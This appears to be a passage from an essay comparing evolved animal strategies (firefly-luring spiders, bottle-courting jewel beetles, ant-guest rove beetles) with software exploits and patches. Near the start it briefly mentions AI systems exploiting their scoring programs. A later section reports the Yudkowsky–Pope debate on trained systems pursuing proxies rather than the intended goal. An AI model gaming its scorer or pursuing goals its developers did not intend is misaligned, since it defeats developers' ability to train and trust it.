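# Evolved strategies as exploits: what the comparison with software hacks and patches gets right and wrong

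## What security engineers mean by an exploit and a patch, and biologists by an adaptation

In computer security, an exploit is a method of using a system's fault to one's own advantage, and a patch is a change that removes the fault. Both words have spread to other fields. Biologists write that parasites exploit their hosts or break their codes, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) write that a trained system exploited the program that scored its work, and that they then patched the program. Biology's older word for a trait that serves its bearer well is "adaptation", which means a trait that exists because it helped the bearer's ancestors survive or reproduce. An adaptation and an exploit can look the same from the outside, but calling something an exploit implies that the thing exploited has a fault, and we can identify a fault only if we have some account of how the thing ought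 to work.

Popular Science applied the word "hacking" to the orb weaver *Araneus ventricosus* in August 2024, in *Spiders may be hacking firefly signals to trap dinner*. Males of its firefly prey, *Abscondita terminalis*, court with trains of several pulses from two lanterns on the abdomen, while females stay put and attract males with single pulses from one lantern. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Spiders manipulate and exploit bioluminescent signals of fireflies*, propose that the spider somehow causes a captured male to flash like a female, and that the false signal draws more males into the web.

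The team worked with 161 webs, according to Smithsonian magazine's *These Spiders Use Captured Fireflies as Flashing Lures to Snare More Prey*. They used tweezers to place netted male fireflies on the webs, sometimes with the spider present and sometimes without, and blacked out some of the males' lanterns with ink. Webs with both a spider and a visibly flashing male caught significantly more fireflies than webs that lacked either. Males alone in a web rarely lured others, which counts against the idea that the odd flashing is a distress signal. Daiqin Li, a member of the team, says in Science News Explores' *This spider traps flashy fireflies as bait to catch related prey* that fireflies in the webs of other spiders did not change their flashes. The orb weavers also wrapped fireflies lightly and left them flashing, but bundled other beetles in thick silk and ate them almost at once.

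So the spider's presence matters, but it is still unclear how. Li suspects the bite or the venom. Kathryn Nagel, who studies spider behaviour at Berkeley, thinks the evidence is too weak to show that the spider's actions directly alter the flashing.

If a spider profits from a male firefly's attraction to single pulses of light, it is literally hacking him only if his response is defective. But flying towards single pulses is how males find females. *Guest-ant social parasites avoid conflict with social hosts using venom signaling* gives the general rule that biologists expect an honest signal and the response to it to evolve together when the response benefits both parties on average. A response can meet that condition even if it leads some males into a web. Calling the response defective requires a standard for how it should work, which people supply in software.

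### Faults, vulnerabilities and patches

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it do something its makers did not intend. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines more precise terms that engineers often use. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and a specification describes that function. A system fails when it departs from its specification, but it can also fail while following the specification exactly, if the specification describes the function badly. For example, if the specification for a cash machine omits any check on the customer's balance, a machine that meets it can still fail the bank by letting customers withdraw more than they have. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the problem, which leaves room for people to judge what was to blame.

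A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone make a system break its specification to their advantage. The working definition for the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, given in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), covers any conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The policy need not be written down, but someone must hold it. The rules give much weight to the judgement of a product's supplier. If the supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, the other organisations that assign catalogue numbers should agree, though the rules include a procedure for disputes.

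Some of the more detailed rules are directly relevant to organisms. A product can become vulnerable without any change to its code, because faster computers have made its encryption breakable or because people have become less tolerant of unencrypted traffic. An inherently imperfect detector, such as a spam filter, is not ordinarily considered vulnerable just because an occasional advertisement gets past it. When several products are faulty because they follow the same specification, each gets its own catalogue entry if there is a secure way to follow that specification. If there isn't, they share a single entry, because the fault is in the specification.

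Some definitions are looser. The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen definitions from publications by NIST and other agencies. Several require a breach of the system's security policy, but another reads, in full, "The inability to withstand adversity." That definition covers a firefly caught in a web, but it also covers a sandcastle at high tide. The comparison between organisms and software is therefore informative only if it uses a stricter definition.

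*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. In relation to exploits, a patch is more narrowly a change that closes a vulnerability. An organisation can also accept the risk, put the vulnerable machine behind a firewall, buy insurance or uninstall the software, but only patches, updates and upgrades to a sound version can remove the vulnerability completely and keep the software's functions. Someone has to test the patch, schedule an outage to install it and perhaps retrain staff, and no patch will come for a product that its vendor has abandoned. Meanwhile, announcing a vulnerability usually makes matters worse for a time, because attackers start writing exploits for it.

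### The machine the programmer meant to build

All of this depends on what somebody intended. The security researcher Thomas Dullien made this dependence part of a formal definition in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

Dullien starts from the machine that the programmer meant to build. In principle, one could describe this intended machine completely by listing its possible states and, for each state and input, the next state and the output. The programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate the intended machine, which does not itself physically exist. The imitation can be faulty. Dullien takes this roundabout approach because, he argues, it is "impossible to even define 'flaw'" without considering what a bug-free version of the software would have been.

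The computer can be in vastly more states than the intended machine has. Some of its states correspond to states of the intended machine. In others, the computer is partway through a step and will complete it whatever input it receives. For example, it may have written a password to memory but not yet the secret that goes with it. The remaining states have no counterpart in the intended machine, and Dullien calls them weird states. Programmers' mistakes are probably the most common way for a computer to enter a weird state, but hardware that accidentally flips a bit can also put it in one.

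A program in a weird state may keep running. Its instructions, written for meaningful states, then operate on meaningless ones, and the result depends on the next input. An attacker who controls the input is therefore programming a computer that nobody designed. Security researchers call this computer a weird machine, a term that dates from a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* Dullien defines a vulnerability as a way to move the computer into a weird state, and an exploit as a series of inputs that programs the weird machine to violate one of the security properties in the specification.

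His worked example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, each pair a password and a secret. When a user sends a new password with a secret, the server stores the pair. When a user sends a password already in the store, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The server prints an error if it has no room for a new pair or if either number is zero.

The security property is that nobody should obtain a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this exact with a game. The attacker prepares an attacking program, and the defender then picks a password and a secret at random. The program exchanges some messages with the server, the defender stores the password and secret there, and the program exchanges some more messages. If the program sends *n* messages in total, the probability that the server prints the defender's secret should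 be at most *n*/2³². There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so a thousand messages should give the attacker at most about one chance in 4.3 million.

Dullien then writes two versions of the server, both of which imitate the same intended machine. The first stores its password-secret pairs in a plain row of memory cells and searches the row from end to end. The second, meant to be more efficient, links its entries in a chain, with each entry holding a password, a secret and the memory address of the next entry. Dullien gives the attacker the unrealistically strong power to halt the server at any moment and flip a single bit of its memory, except in a few protected cells.

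Changing that one bit is enough to defeat the chained version. The attacker changes an address so that it points one cell too far along. The server then reads the entry out of step and mistakes a secret that the attacker stored earlier for a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the server follows its normal routine for a correct password, which is to print the next cell and mark the entry as free. In doing so, it overwrites the defender's real password with a memory address. The attacker, who knows the address, sends it as a password and receives the defender's secret, even though the server has executed every instruction in its proper order.

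The same power gives an attacker almost no advantage against the plain row. Dullien proves that an attacker without the bit flip could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra messages, which is very few compared with 4.3 billion. Some flips do put this version into a weird state, for instance by leaving two entries with the same password, but no series of inputs leads from there to a breach of the security property. A system can therefore enter a state its designer never intended without becoming exploitable.

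Programmers seldom write out the intended machine. Dullien remarks that they often work from a specification that is highly incomplete or does not exist, so the standard for what counts as a bug may exist mainly in a few people's heads, but it does exist. A firefly's nervous system has states and inputs, much as the server does, but it has no programmer who meant it to work differently. Philosophers with different theories of biological function disagree about whether natural selection can stand in for the programmer.

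### Hacks that follow the rules

Dullien's definition covers programs that imitate the intended machine badly, but not the cash machine that imitates its intended machine perfectly and still gives money away. In *Everything Is Hackable*, the security writer Bruce Schneier gives a wider definition that covers such cases. He defines a hack as a move that a system's rules allow but its designers neither foresaw nor wanted.

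His standard example is the tax code, a set of rules for calculating what a person owes from facts about their income. Loopholes are its vulnerabilities, and avoidance strategies are its exploits. This example has no equivalent of a weird state, because the rules are applied to the accountant's figures exactly as written, yet the result defeats what the legislators wanted. Avižienis and colleagues would say that the specification did not adequately describe the function.

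Because the definition depends on what the designers want, a hack can stop being one even if the trick stays the same. Schneier observes that once enough people use a successful hack, either somebody patches the system to prevent it or the system expands to include it. Motor racing's authorities, for example, banned a six-wheeled Formula One car in 1983, whereas the curved stick became part of ice hockey because it made play more exciting. Airlines took a middle course with passengers who fly only to collect frequent-flier miles, leaving the practice legal but changing their schemes to make it less rewarding.

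Schneier calls this process evolution, so the two fields borrow from each other. In his examples, however, a sports federation or an airline judges the trick and acts. He thinks this is how it should be, because hackers always believe their own loopholes are a good idea and society needs a way to find out whether they are.

### Adaptation, and who does the searching

Natural selection occurs, with no such committee, wherever organisms differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and those differences affect how many offspring the organisms leave. National Geographic's *Divine Worms* gives a simplified example. A species of tapeworm lives only in wildebeest, which lions often eat. Worms that die with their host leave no more offspring. Then a mutation allows a tiny fraction of the swallowed worms to survive and leave in the lion's droppings. Those worms reproduce, their descendants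 inherit the mutation, and over generations it becomes common. Further mutations that improve survival inside lions spread in the same way.

By the end, the worm's ability to survive in a lion is an adaptation, which means that the ability is there because it helped earlier worms to reproduce. The definition does not require a fault in the lion.

Biologists call a useful feature an adaptation only if it spread because of that use. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the term exaptation for a feature that did not spread because of its current use. The usual example is feathers, which may have first spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. Signals may often start as exaptations too. *Kairomone-like activity of bile and bile components*, a study of how water fleas detect fish by chemicals in the water, cites a theory that many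 signalling systems grew out of chemical cues that were already present. Selection then maintains the signal as long as it benefits the sender, and other species may come to use it for their own benefit, which the study calls "hijacking". In Gould and Vrba's terms, the original cue is an exaptation, and any later refinements that spread because they improved the signal are adaptations.

Biologists also speak loosely of intentions. *Behavioral responses of a parasitoid fly to rapidly evolving host signals* contrasts the "intended receivers" of an animal's call with the predators and parasites that eavesdrop on it. The phrase can be read as shorthand for the animals whose responses, in past generations, made calling worthwhile for the caller. Dullien relies heavily on the word "intended", and it is unclear whether this shorthand can serve the same purpose.

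An innate strategy is behaviour that an organism inherits and does not have to learn, as when a young orb weaver spins a serviceable web without having watched another spider do it. A learned strategy depends on the individual's own experience, as when a rat avoids a food that once made it ill. Most behaviour mixes the two. The rat, for example, inherits its readiness to connect illness with food. Researchers cannot tell from capture counts whether the spider that leaves fireflies flashing in its web inherits the habit of wrapping them lightly or learns it from a few nights of successful hunting. To find out, they would need to test spiders reared without fireflies.

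Whether a strategy is innate or learned determines who, or what, did the searching. For an innate strategy, a lineage did it. Mutations arose without regard to their usefulness, differences in reproduction sorted them, and the results accumulated in the genes over thousands of generations, so no single spider had to discover anything. For a learned strategy, one animal searched by trial and error in its own lifetime, and what it found dies with it unless others copy it. Training an AI system is a third kind of search, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers that govern the system's behaviour to raise a score that people chose. Like the spider, the finished system may carry out a trick that it did not discover in any ordinary sense, because training had already built the trick in.

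A person writing a software exploit, by contrast, can read the program and reason about what its programmer overlooked. She still has to experiment because, as Dullien points out, the weird machine has no manual and the attacker must work out what each input does. The speed of these searches varies enormously, and so does the time a defender has to respond. In *The Big Idea* (2023), Schneier worries that AI systems will find dozens or hundreds of loopholes in financial rules, while the institutions that close them still work at a human pace.

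Anyone who calls an evolved or trained strategy an exploit, and talks of patching it, therefore owes answers to five questions.

1. Whose intention sets the standard? Dullien's server has a programmer, and the tax code has a legislature.
2. Where does the fault lie? It may be in the system as built or in the specification behind it. There may also be no fault, if the system does as well as anything could in its circumstances.
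3. Who or what found the exploit: a lineage, an individual, a training process, or a person who understood the target?
4. Who can repair it, and at what cost? A patch presupposes someone with access to the system and a reason to change it, and the change may damage something that worked.
5. What happens after the repair? Dullien warns that a defence against one particular way of attacking may cost the attacker only a single effort to get round it, and the CVE Program's rules allow the insecurity left behind by an incomplete fix to count as a new vulnerability.

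## Beetles that court beer bottles, and whether natural selection sets a specification

Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* try to mate with beer bottles, which wastes their time and may kill them. Neither the drinker nor the brewer gains anything from this. It is easiest to ask whose intention sets the standard in a case like this, where nobody is exploiting anything.

Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described the behaviour in 1983 in a short paper, *Beetles on the Bottle*. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) retells how the two biologists came across it. They were looking for insects near Dongara, in Western Australia, when they saw a male beetle gripping the base of a "stubby", a squat bottle of golden-brown glass. Its genitals were extended, and shaking the bottle did not dislodge it. They found three more stubbies, two with males attached. Gwynne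 and Rentz then set four stubbies on open ground where flying males could see them. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all. None left until the biologists removed it, and one held on while ants bit its genitals.

Rentz, in *Beetles on bottle* (2011), attributes the males' attraction to the colour of the glass and the small bumps around the base. Females are golden brown, dimpled and larger than males, and they cannot fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. Beer was not the attraction, because the bottles were long dry and the males did not gather at the necks.

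The trial could not separate the effects of colour and texture, because every bottle had both. *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879* (Weir, 2008) mentions a male photographed on a piece of orange peel, which is also dimpled. But in 2015 rangers in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety vests, traffic cones and vehicle markers, so colour may be enough. Scent may play a part in normal courtship. *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879* (Bellamy and Weir, 2008) includes one observer's report of males flying to females that were releasing pheromones. It also treats the western beetles as a separate species, *J. saundersii*, the name Rentz now uses for the bottle beetle.

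In the popular version of the story, as told by KUNC, beer companies learned that their bottles were affecting the beetle population and replaced the bumps with smooth glass, after which the males lost interest. Now I Know's *Hitting the Bottle* credits the brand Emu and quotes KUNC's article. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, also state that the manufacturer freed the males by removing the bumps, but they give no source. Neither their paper nor KUNC quotes a brewer or gives beetle counts from before and after the change.

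The bottle has probably changed. Anthony Desmond, a district manager in Western Australia's parks department, said in 2016 that current stubbies were mostly darker than the old ones and lacked the bumps. He described the idea that the Swan Brewery had made the change for the beetles' sake as a rumour.

### Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary traps

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural cue that provokes a stronger response than the cue itself. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of a jellyfish with fluorescent lures, describes classic experiments in which herring gull chicks reacted more to a model beak with an exaggerated red spot than to a lifelike one, and adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg".

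Such responses can persist because selection acts only on situations that animals meet. Suppose that male beetles that preferred large brown females left more offspring, because large females lay more eggs. A male might inherit the open-ended rule "the bigger and browner, the better", or a rule with an upper limit. Both rules worked equally well as long as males met nothing bigger and browner than a female beetle, which changed when people started throwing bottles out of cars.

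Biologists call the result an evolutionary trap. The environment changes quickly, usually because of people, and a cue that used to lead animals to a good outcome now leads them to a bad one. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, warn that a trapped population can shrink past the point of recovery before it adapts.

Robertson and Blumstein say that demonstrating a trap requires showing that animals choose an option and that they survive or reproduce less well than they would with another available option. The trap is "severe" if they prefer the worse option and "equal-preference" if they cannot tell the two apart. If nothing better is available, there is no trap. The bottle case is less well documented by this standard than its fame suggests. Robertson and Blumstein write that the males ignored fertile females nearby, but the trial with four stubbies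 included no females for comparison and did not measure any male's offspring.

People usually disarm a trap by changing the environment rather than the animal. Solar panels polarise light much as water does, and aquatic insects lay eggs on them. A white grid across the panels removes almost all of the attraction. In Florida, where hatchling turtles crawled towards street lamps and away from the sea, the authorities had the lamps replaced with ones whose longer wavelengths turtles cannot see. Robertson and Blumstein report that nest counts of green turtles rose a hundredfold after this and other conservation measures. The hatchlings presumably still crawl towards light, so the patch, if it was one, changed the lighting near the beach and not the turtles' behaviour.

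Other people set such traps on purpose. Robertson (2017) reviews their use in pest control and finds them effective and highly specific to the target species. Decoys seem promising for catching the emerald ash borer, a relative of the bottle beetle that kills ash trees. *Semiochemical and Communication Ecology of the Emerald Ash Borer, Agrilus planipennis* describes males trying to mate with dead beetles pinned to leaves. But decoys don't always work. In *Enhancing Buprestidae monitoring in Europe*, adding ash borer decoys to traps did not increase the catch of jewel beetles. A male that lands on a sticky decoy still makes much the same mistake as a male on a bottle, though only the decoy was meant to fool him. So the behaviour is a mistake whether or not someone is exploiting it.

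### Function as the effect that selection favoured

A program's behavior is a mistake when it departs from what Dullien calls the intended machine, the fault-free system that the programmer meant to build. In biology, the leading candidate for a substitute for this standard is a trait's history of selection.

The philosopher Larry Wright, in *Functions* (1973), proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), tied biological functions to natural selection. On their account, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that caused selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so the function of a heart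 is to pump blood.

This gives a standard that an individual trait can fail to meet. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, so it malfunctions. But no part of the male beetle on a bottle is broken. Millikan points out that traits perform their functions only in conditions like those in which earlier instances succeeded. Sperm, for example, have the function of fertilising eggs, though very few get the chance. The male's way of recognising mates has the function of leading him to females. When it fails to do so at a littered roadside, it is not malfunctioning, because the conditions are unlike those in which it succeeded before.

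Selection therefore supplies something like a specification, but a much less complete one than Dullien's. His intended machine has a definite next state for every input. No ancestor of the beetle met a bottle, so selection never favoured one response to bottles over another. Courting a bottle does not serve the purpose for which the response evolved, but we cannot say which response would have been correct, only that almost any other would have wasted less time.

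Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) offers a rival account that leaves history out. A part's function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of a larger system we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump because pumping explains how blood circulates. One attraction of this view is that it fits the work of William Harvey, who worked out what hearts do in the seventeenth century with no idea of natural selection. Neander replies that she is analysing what biologists mean by "function" today, and that Harvey need not have meant the same thing.

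On Cummins's account, whether the beetle errs depends on what we are trying to explain. If we want to know how males find mates, their response to brown, bumpy objects contributes nothing when the object is a bottle. Someone designing a beetle trap would rather know how males pick out brown, bumpy objects, and for that purpose the response works perfectly. Neither choice of capacity to explain is wrong, so the account cannot provide a standard that belongs to the beetle independently of our interests.

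Paul Sheldon Davies goes further in *Norms of Nature* (2001) and denies that selection sets norms at all. He argues that if an organ belongs to the functional category "heart" because it has the capacity for which selection favoured hearts, then an organ that cannot pump falls outside the category, and no heart can malfunction. Defenders of selected effects answer that a diseased heart is still a heart, even if it cannot pump, because it is the same inherited organ as the hearts of the animal's ancestors.

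That seems a good answer to the puzzle about categories, but a deeper doubt remains. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and it is hard to see how this fact about the past could oblige a heart to do anything now. Millikan and Neander can concede this, because their norms do not involve obligation or approval. When they say a heart is "supposed to" pump, they are comparing it with the earlier hearts whose pumping explains why hearts exist. That comparison is enough to sort successes from failures, but it sets a far weaker standard than a programmer's intention, because a heart that fails does not frustrate any designer's wishes.

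### The frog and the pellet

Even those who accept the selected-effect account disagree about what selection favoured. Their standard example is the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded signals from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. Some fibres responded best when a small dark object entered and moved about in the field of view, and the team suggested that these served to detect bugs. A frog will also snap at a small dark pellet an experimenter moves past it.

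A frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error if the function of its detector is to detect flies. If the function is to detect small, dark, moving things, the detector has worked correctly and the frog was just unlucky. Nearly all the small, dark, moving things within reach in the ponds where frogs evolved were edible insects, so the record of which frogs survived fits both descriptions. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that selection cannot determine which description is correct, and that meaning and error therefore cannot be grounded in selection.

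Millikan thinks that natural selection can determine what the frog's signal is about. She looks at what the rest of the frog needed from the signal. Snapping helped ancestral frogs when it put food in their stomachs, and the food's darkness didn't nourish them. She concludes that the signal is about frog food, and that the frog is mistaken when it snaps at the pellet.

Neander disagrees, in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), although she too holds that functions are selected effects. She points out that a trait usually helps through a chain of effects. In her example, a mutation changes the structure of an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live on higher ground. Selection favoured the trait for all of these effects, but the one most specific to haemoglobin comes earliest in the chain. If the antelope fails to thrive because a predator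 has moved uphill, we do not blame its haemoglobin. Likewise, the effect most specific to the frog's detector is responding to small, dark, moving things, so a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has not misdetected anything. It would misdetect if damage made its detector respond to, say, something large and still.

The same choice arises for the beetle. On a reading like Millikan's, the male has mistaken a bottle for a female. On one like Neander's, his visual system has correctly represented something large, brown and shiny, and the failure comes later, when mating with it produces no eggs.

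Software has a similar problem. The cash machine that never checks a customer's balance does exactly what its specification requires and still fails the bank. Engineers can call the specification faulty because the bank can tell them what the machine was for. For the frog, people came up with both "detect small, dark, moving things" and "detect food" afterwards, and the frog had no designer who could say which is right. Neander and Millikan give reasons for preferring one description to the other. Those reasons may be good, but anyone who says that a pellet exploits a fault in the frog has already chosen between the descriptions.

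### Signals that exploit an existing bias

Unlike the beer bottle, many signals evolved to attract animals that were already disposed to respond to something similar. A sensory trap is a mating signal that works by triggering a response that evolved for another purpose, such as finding food. Predators can also take advantage of existing responses.

*Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?* (Tagawa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions for showing that a predator exploits a bias in its prey's perception. The bias must have arisen independently of the predator, the predator must have a trait that matches it, the predator must catch that prey in the wild, and altering the trait must change the catch as predicted. The team applied these conditions to a sundew, a plant with sticky leaves, on Kinmen Island in Taiwan. Many sap-sucking insects prefer yellow to green,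 probably because yellowish leaves often have more nutritious sap. The sundew's leaves were brighter and yellower than the surrounding grass, it caught many of these insects, and yellow sticky cards caught more of them than green or white ones. But flies made up a larger share of the plants' catch than of the yellow cards' catch, and sap-suckers a smaller share, so colour is only part of the explanation.

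None of the four conditions requires the insect to have a fault. Attraction to yellow is a good way to find food, even if it sometimes leads the insect to a carnivorous sundew.

Some sensory traps benefit the animal that responds to them. Male fiddler crabs of the species *Uca terpsichores* take advantage of females' fear of predators. They wave an enlarged claw above the horizon, where crabs' eyes are attuned to predators, and some build a hood of sand beside their burrows. A female crossing open mud tends to head for a hood as she would for cover. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* (Perez, Christy and Backwell, 2016) describes 28 females filmed choosing mates in Panama. The males they chose were no larger than the rejected neighbours and did not wave differently. The paper concludes that the displays serve mainly as beacons that guide a female to a burrow where she is safe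 from birds.

The sea lamprey, an eel-shaped fish that spawns in rivers, shows how such a signal can change over time. Before spawning, adults swim upstream towards the smell of larvae, which leads them to places where young lampreys can thrive. The smell includes a bile acid called 3kPZS. Mature males release it too, and it draws females that are ready to spawn to their nests. In some related species, larvae release 3kPZS but males do not use it to attract females, which suggests that the response to larvae came first and that males took advantage of it later.

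A female ready to spawn has a few days to a week to find a male, so following larvae by mistake could make her miss her chance. Earlier experiments showed that she avoids this by losing her preference for 3kPZS when the water contains at least as much of a second substance, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release much less.

Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, tested whether females also make this distinction earlier, while they are still migrating. They released tagged females in a Michigan river, about 250 metres downstream of an island that split the current, and pumped odours into the two channels. One mixture had ten parts PZS to one part 3kPZS, as in larval odour, and the other had a hundred parts 3kPZS to one part PZS, as in male odour. Each mixture attracted females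 when tested alone, and they showed no significant preference when both were offered at once. But only 31 of the 140 females in this last test entered either channel, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference.

When the team used the complete natural odours, migrating females preferred the odour of larvae to that of males. Fissette and colleagues suspect that other attractive ingredients in the larval odour explain this, but acknowledge that the females might use some substance other than PZS to tell the two sources of 3kPZS apart.

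On their interpretation, females changed their response only where confusion harmed them. A migrating female that follows the smell of males still reaches a river suitable for spawning, so she loses little. For a female that is ready to spawn, the signal now reliably leads to a mate. Splitfin fish reached a similar result in a different way. Males have a yellow tail band that resembles a damselfly larva, and females once tried to eat it. This made them worse at finding food, and they eventually stopped treating that kind of yellow movement as prey. But they still use the band to choose mates, and because producing it is a burden on the male, it indicates something about his quality.

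Like a good patch, the lamprey's use of PZS ended a harmful confusion and left the older response to larvae working. But it did not block the males' trick, as a patch would have. The trick became part of the system, as the curved stick became part of ice hockey in Schneier's example, although no federation approved the trick.

### Does contraception hack evolution?

People sometimes say that humans have "hacked" evolution with contraception, because it lets them enjoy sex without having the offspring that sexual desire evolved to produce. *Evolution of the polycrisis* points out that researchers usually use the term "evolutionary mismatch" for humans, rather than "trap". *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes many psychological adaptations as if-then rules. For example, the rule "if food tastes sweet, eat it" worked well when sweetness meant ripe fruit, but it serves people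 badly in a supermarket.

Contraception resembles the bottle case in that it satisfies a desire without producing the desire's evolved effect. But a couple who use a condom, unlike the beetles, have not mistaken one thing for another. They know that sex can lead to pregnancy and prefer that it doesn't. Nor is contraception a hack in Schneier's sense, because a hack has to be something that a system's designers did not want, and evolution has no designers and no wants. A selected-effect theorist can say at most that sexual desire is not performing one of its functions.

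The contraceptive pill looks more like an exploit in how it works and how it was designed. Its synthetic hormones suppress the brain signals that trigger ovulation, and chemists who understood that mechanism designed them to do so. Yet a woman who takes the pill wants this result. Her intention is the only one in this case that could set a standard for how her body should work, and the pill meets that standard.

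In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that organisms carry out adaptations, which exist because they raised fitness in the past, rather than pursuing fitness itself. This is the sound point behind the talk of hacking, and he borrowed the distinction from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. People eat sugar because it tastes good, and they still like it after learning that it is unhealthy. On this view, using contraception is not a rebellion against natural selection, because people never had fitness as their goal.

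In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applied this point to AI. Over a very long time, natural selection favoured one simple quantity, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach later generations, including those passed on by its relatives. It produced humans, who want food, sex, friendship and much else, but hardly ever fitness itself. These desires promoted fitness in the ancestral environment, but stopped doing so reliably once humans could change their surroundings. So training an AI system to score highly on some measure, even an exact one, does not ensure that it will pursue that measure in new circumstances. It may pursue other things that happened to accompany high scores in training.

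The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that evolution selected genes, which set up a brain that learns and some circuits that reward it, and that each person's values then form during that person's life. Evolution therefore did not train human minds the way developers train an AI system. People like ice cream, for example, because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. In his view, ancestral and modern humans are more like two systems trained in different environments than like one system that behaved well in training and badly after its release into a new environment. Pope's lesson for developers is simply not to reward AI systems for bad actions.

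This seems right about ice cream, and it weakens the analogy considerably. It applies less well to the beetle, because the male probably inherits his response to large brown objects rather than learning to like bottles by being rewarded for mounting them. His case is closer to the one that worries Yudkowsky, in which an animal or system with a fixed disposition encounters something new. Pope's remedy also depends on whether developers can recognise a bad action when they reward it.

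Another critic, Jacob Cannell, doubts that humans are an example of failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), he argues that our species, with some eight billion members, has been an extraordinary success as measured by gene copies. That success may not last, because birth rates have fallen below replacement level in more than half of the world's countries. But it may also return without a designer's help. If people differ in how much they want children, and some of that difference is heritable, selection will favour those who want them more, now that sex alone no longer reliably produces children.

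## The rove beetle that passes as an ant

In 1971 the biologist Bert Hölldobler wrote in Scientific American's *Communication between Ants and Their Guests* that the beetles that ants feed and shelter in their nests had "broken the ant's code". Fountain Magazine's *Ants and Their Guests* retells the observations behind the phrase. Larvae of the European rove beetle *Atemeles pubicollis* grow up in the brood chambers of a wood ant. They give off a substance that makes the ants groom them, and they beg as ant larvae do, by rearing up and tapping an adult ant's mouth until it regurgitates a drop of food. They beg more intensely than ant larvae and get more food, much as an exaggerated red spot gets more pecks from a gull chick. The ants still accepted adult beetles after Hölldobler altered their shape and colour, so he concluded that acceptance depended on communication rather than appearance.

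The metaphor has lasted. In ASU News' *The dangerous game of the 'highwayman' beetle* (2017), the biologist Christina Kwapich uses it for another beetle, which waits beside foraging trails, makes returning ants regurgitate, and gets 1.8 times as much food as the other ants. Hölldobler and Kwapich (2019) are a little more careful in *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Dinarda dentata*, writing that "one can say" the most specialised guests have broken parts of the code. An article in Mental Floss goes further and describes such guests as "hacking" their hosts' chemical communication.

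A human codebreaker works out a secret that somebody devised, but it isn't clear that a beetle in an ants' nest works anything out, or that anybody devised a secret for it to work out.

### How ants recognise their nestmates

Ants, like insects generally, have a thin coat of waxy hydrocarbons on their bodies. According to *Genomic Architecture of Nestmate Recognition Cues in the Desert Ant*, different species carry different sets of compounds, while colonies of one species differ mainly in the relative amounts. An ant touches a newcomer with its antennae and, as *Cuticular hydrocarbon reception by sensory neurons in basiconic sensilla* describes, can quickly tell from subtle differences in the blend whether the newcomer belongs to the colony. It tolerates nestmates and attacks strangers, which keeps outsiders away from the colony's food, young and territory.

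Ants use the hydrocarbon blend as a proxy for whether a newcomer will help or rob the colony. A colony's blend changes over time with its members' genes and surroundings, so ants have to keep learning which blend to accept, and they can learn to tolerate the wrong one. In *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile in Acromyrmex echinatior*, researchers exposed leaf-cutting ants to hydrocarbons from another species for three days. Those ants then spent less time threatening that odour with open mandibles than unexposed ants did. The same treatment with the odour of other colonies of their own species gave no clear result.

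### One beetle copies the blend and another takes it

In *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22*, Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues (2026) studied three rove beetles that live with the velvety tree ant, *Liometopum occidentale*, in Southern California. The ant's colonies hold about a million workers and are highly aggressive towards other animals. The three beetles' last common ancestor lived about 89 million years ago and probably did not associate with ants, so each lineage began living with them independently.

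One of the beetles, *Platyusa sonomae*, carries almost all the compounds in the ants' blend, but in somewhat different proportions and with a few extras. It stays mostly at nest entrances and along trails, where it eats adult workers. Another, *Sceptobius lativentris*, differs from its colony's average blend no more than an individual ant does. It lives inside the nest and eats eggs and larvae, and the workers feed it mouth to mouth.

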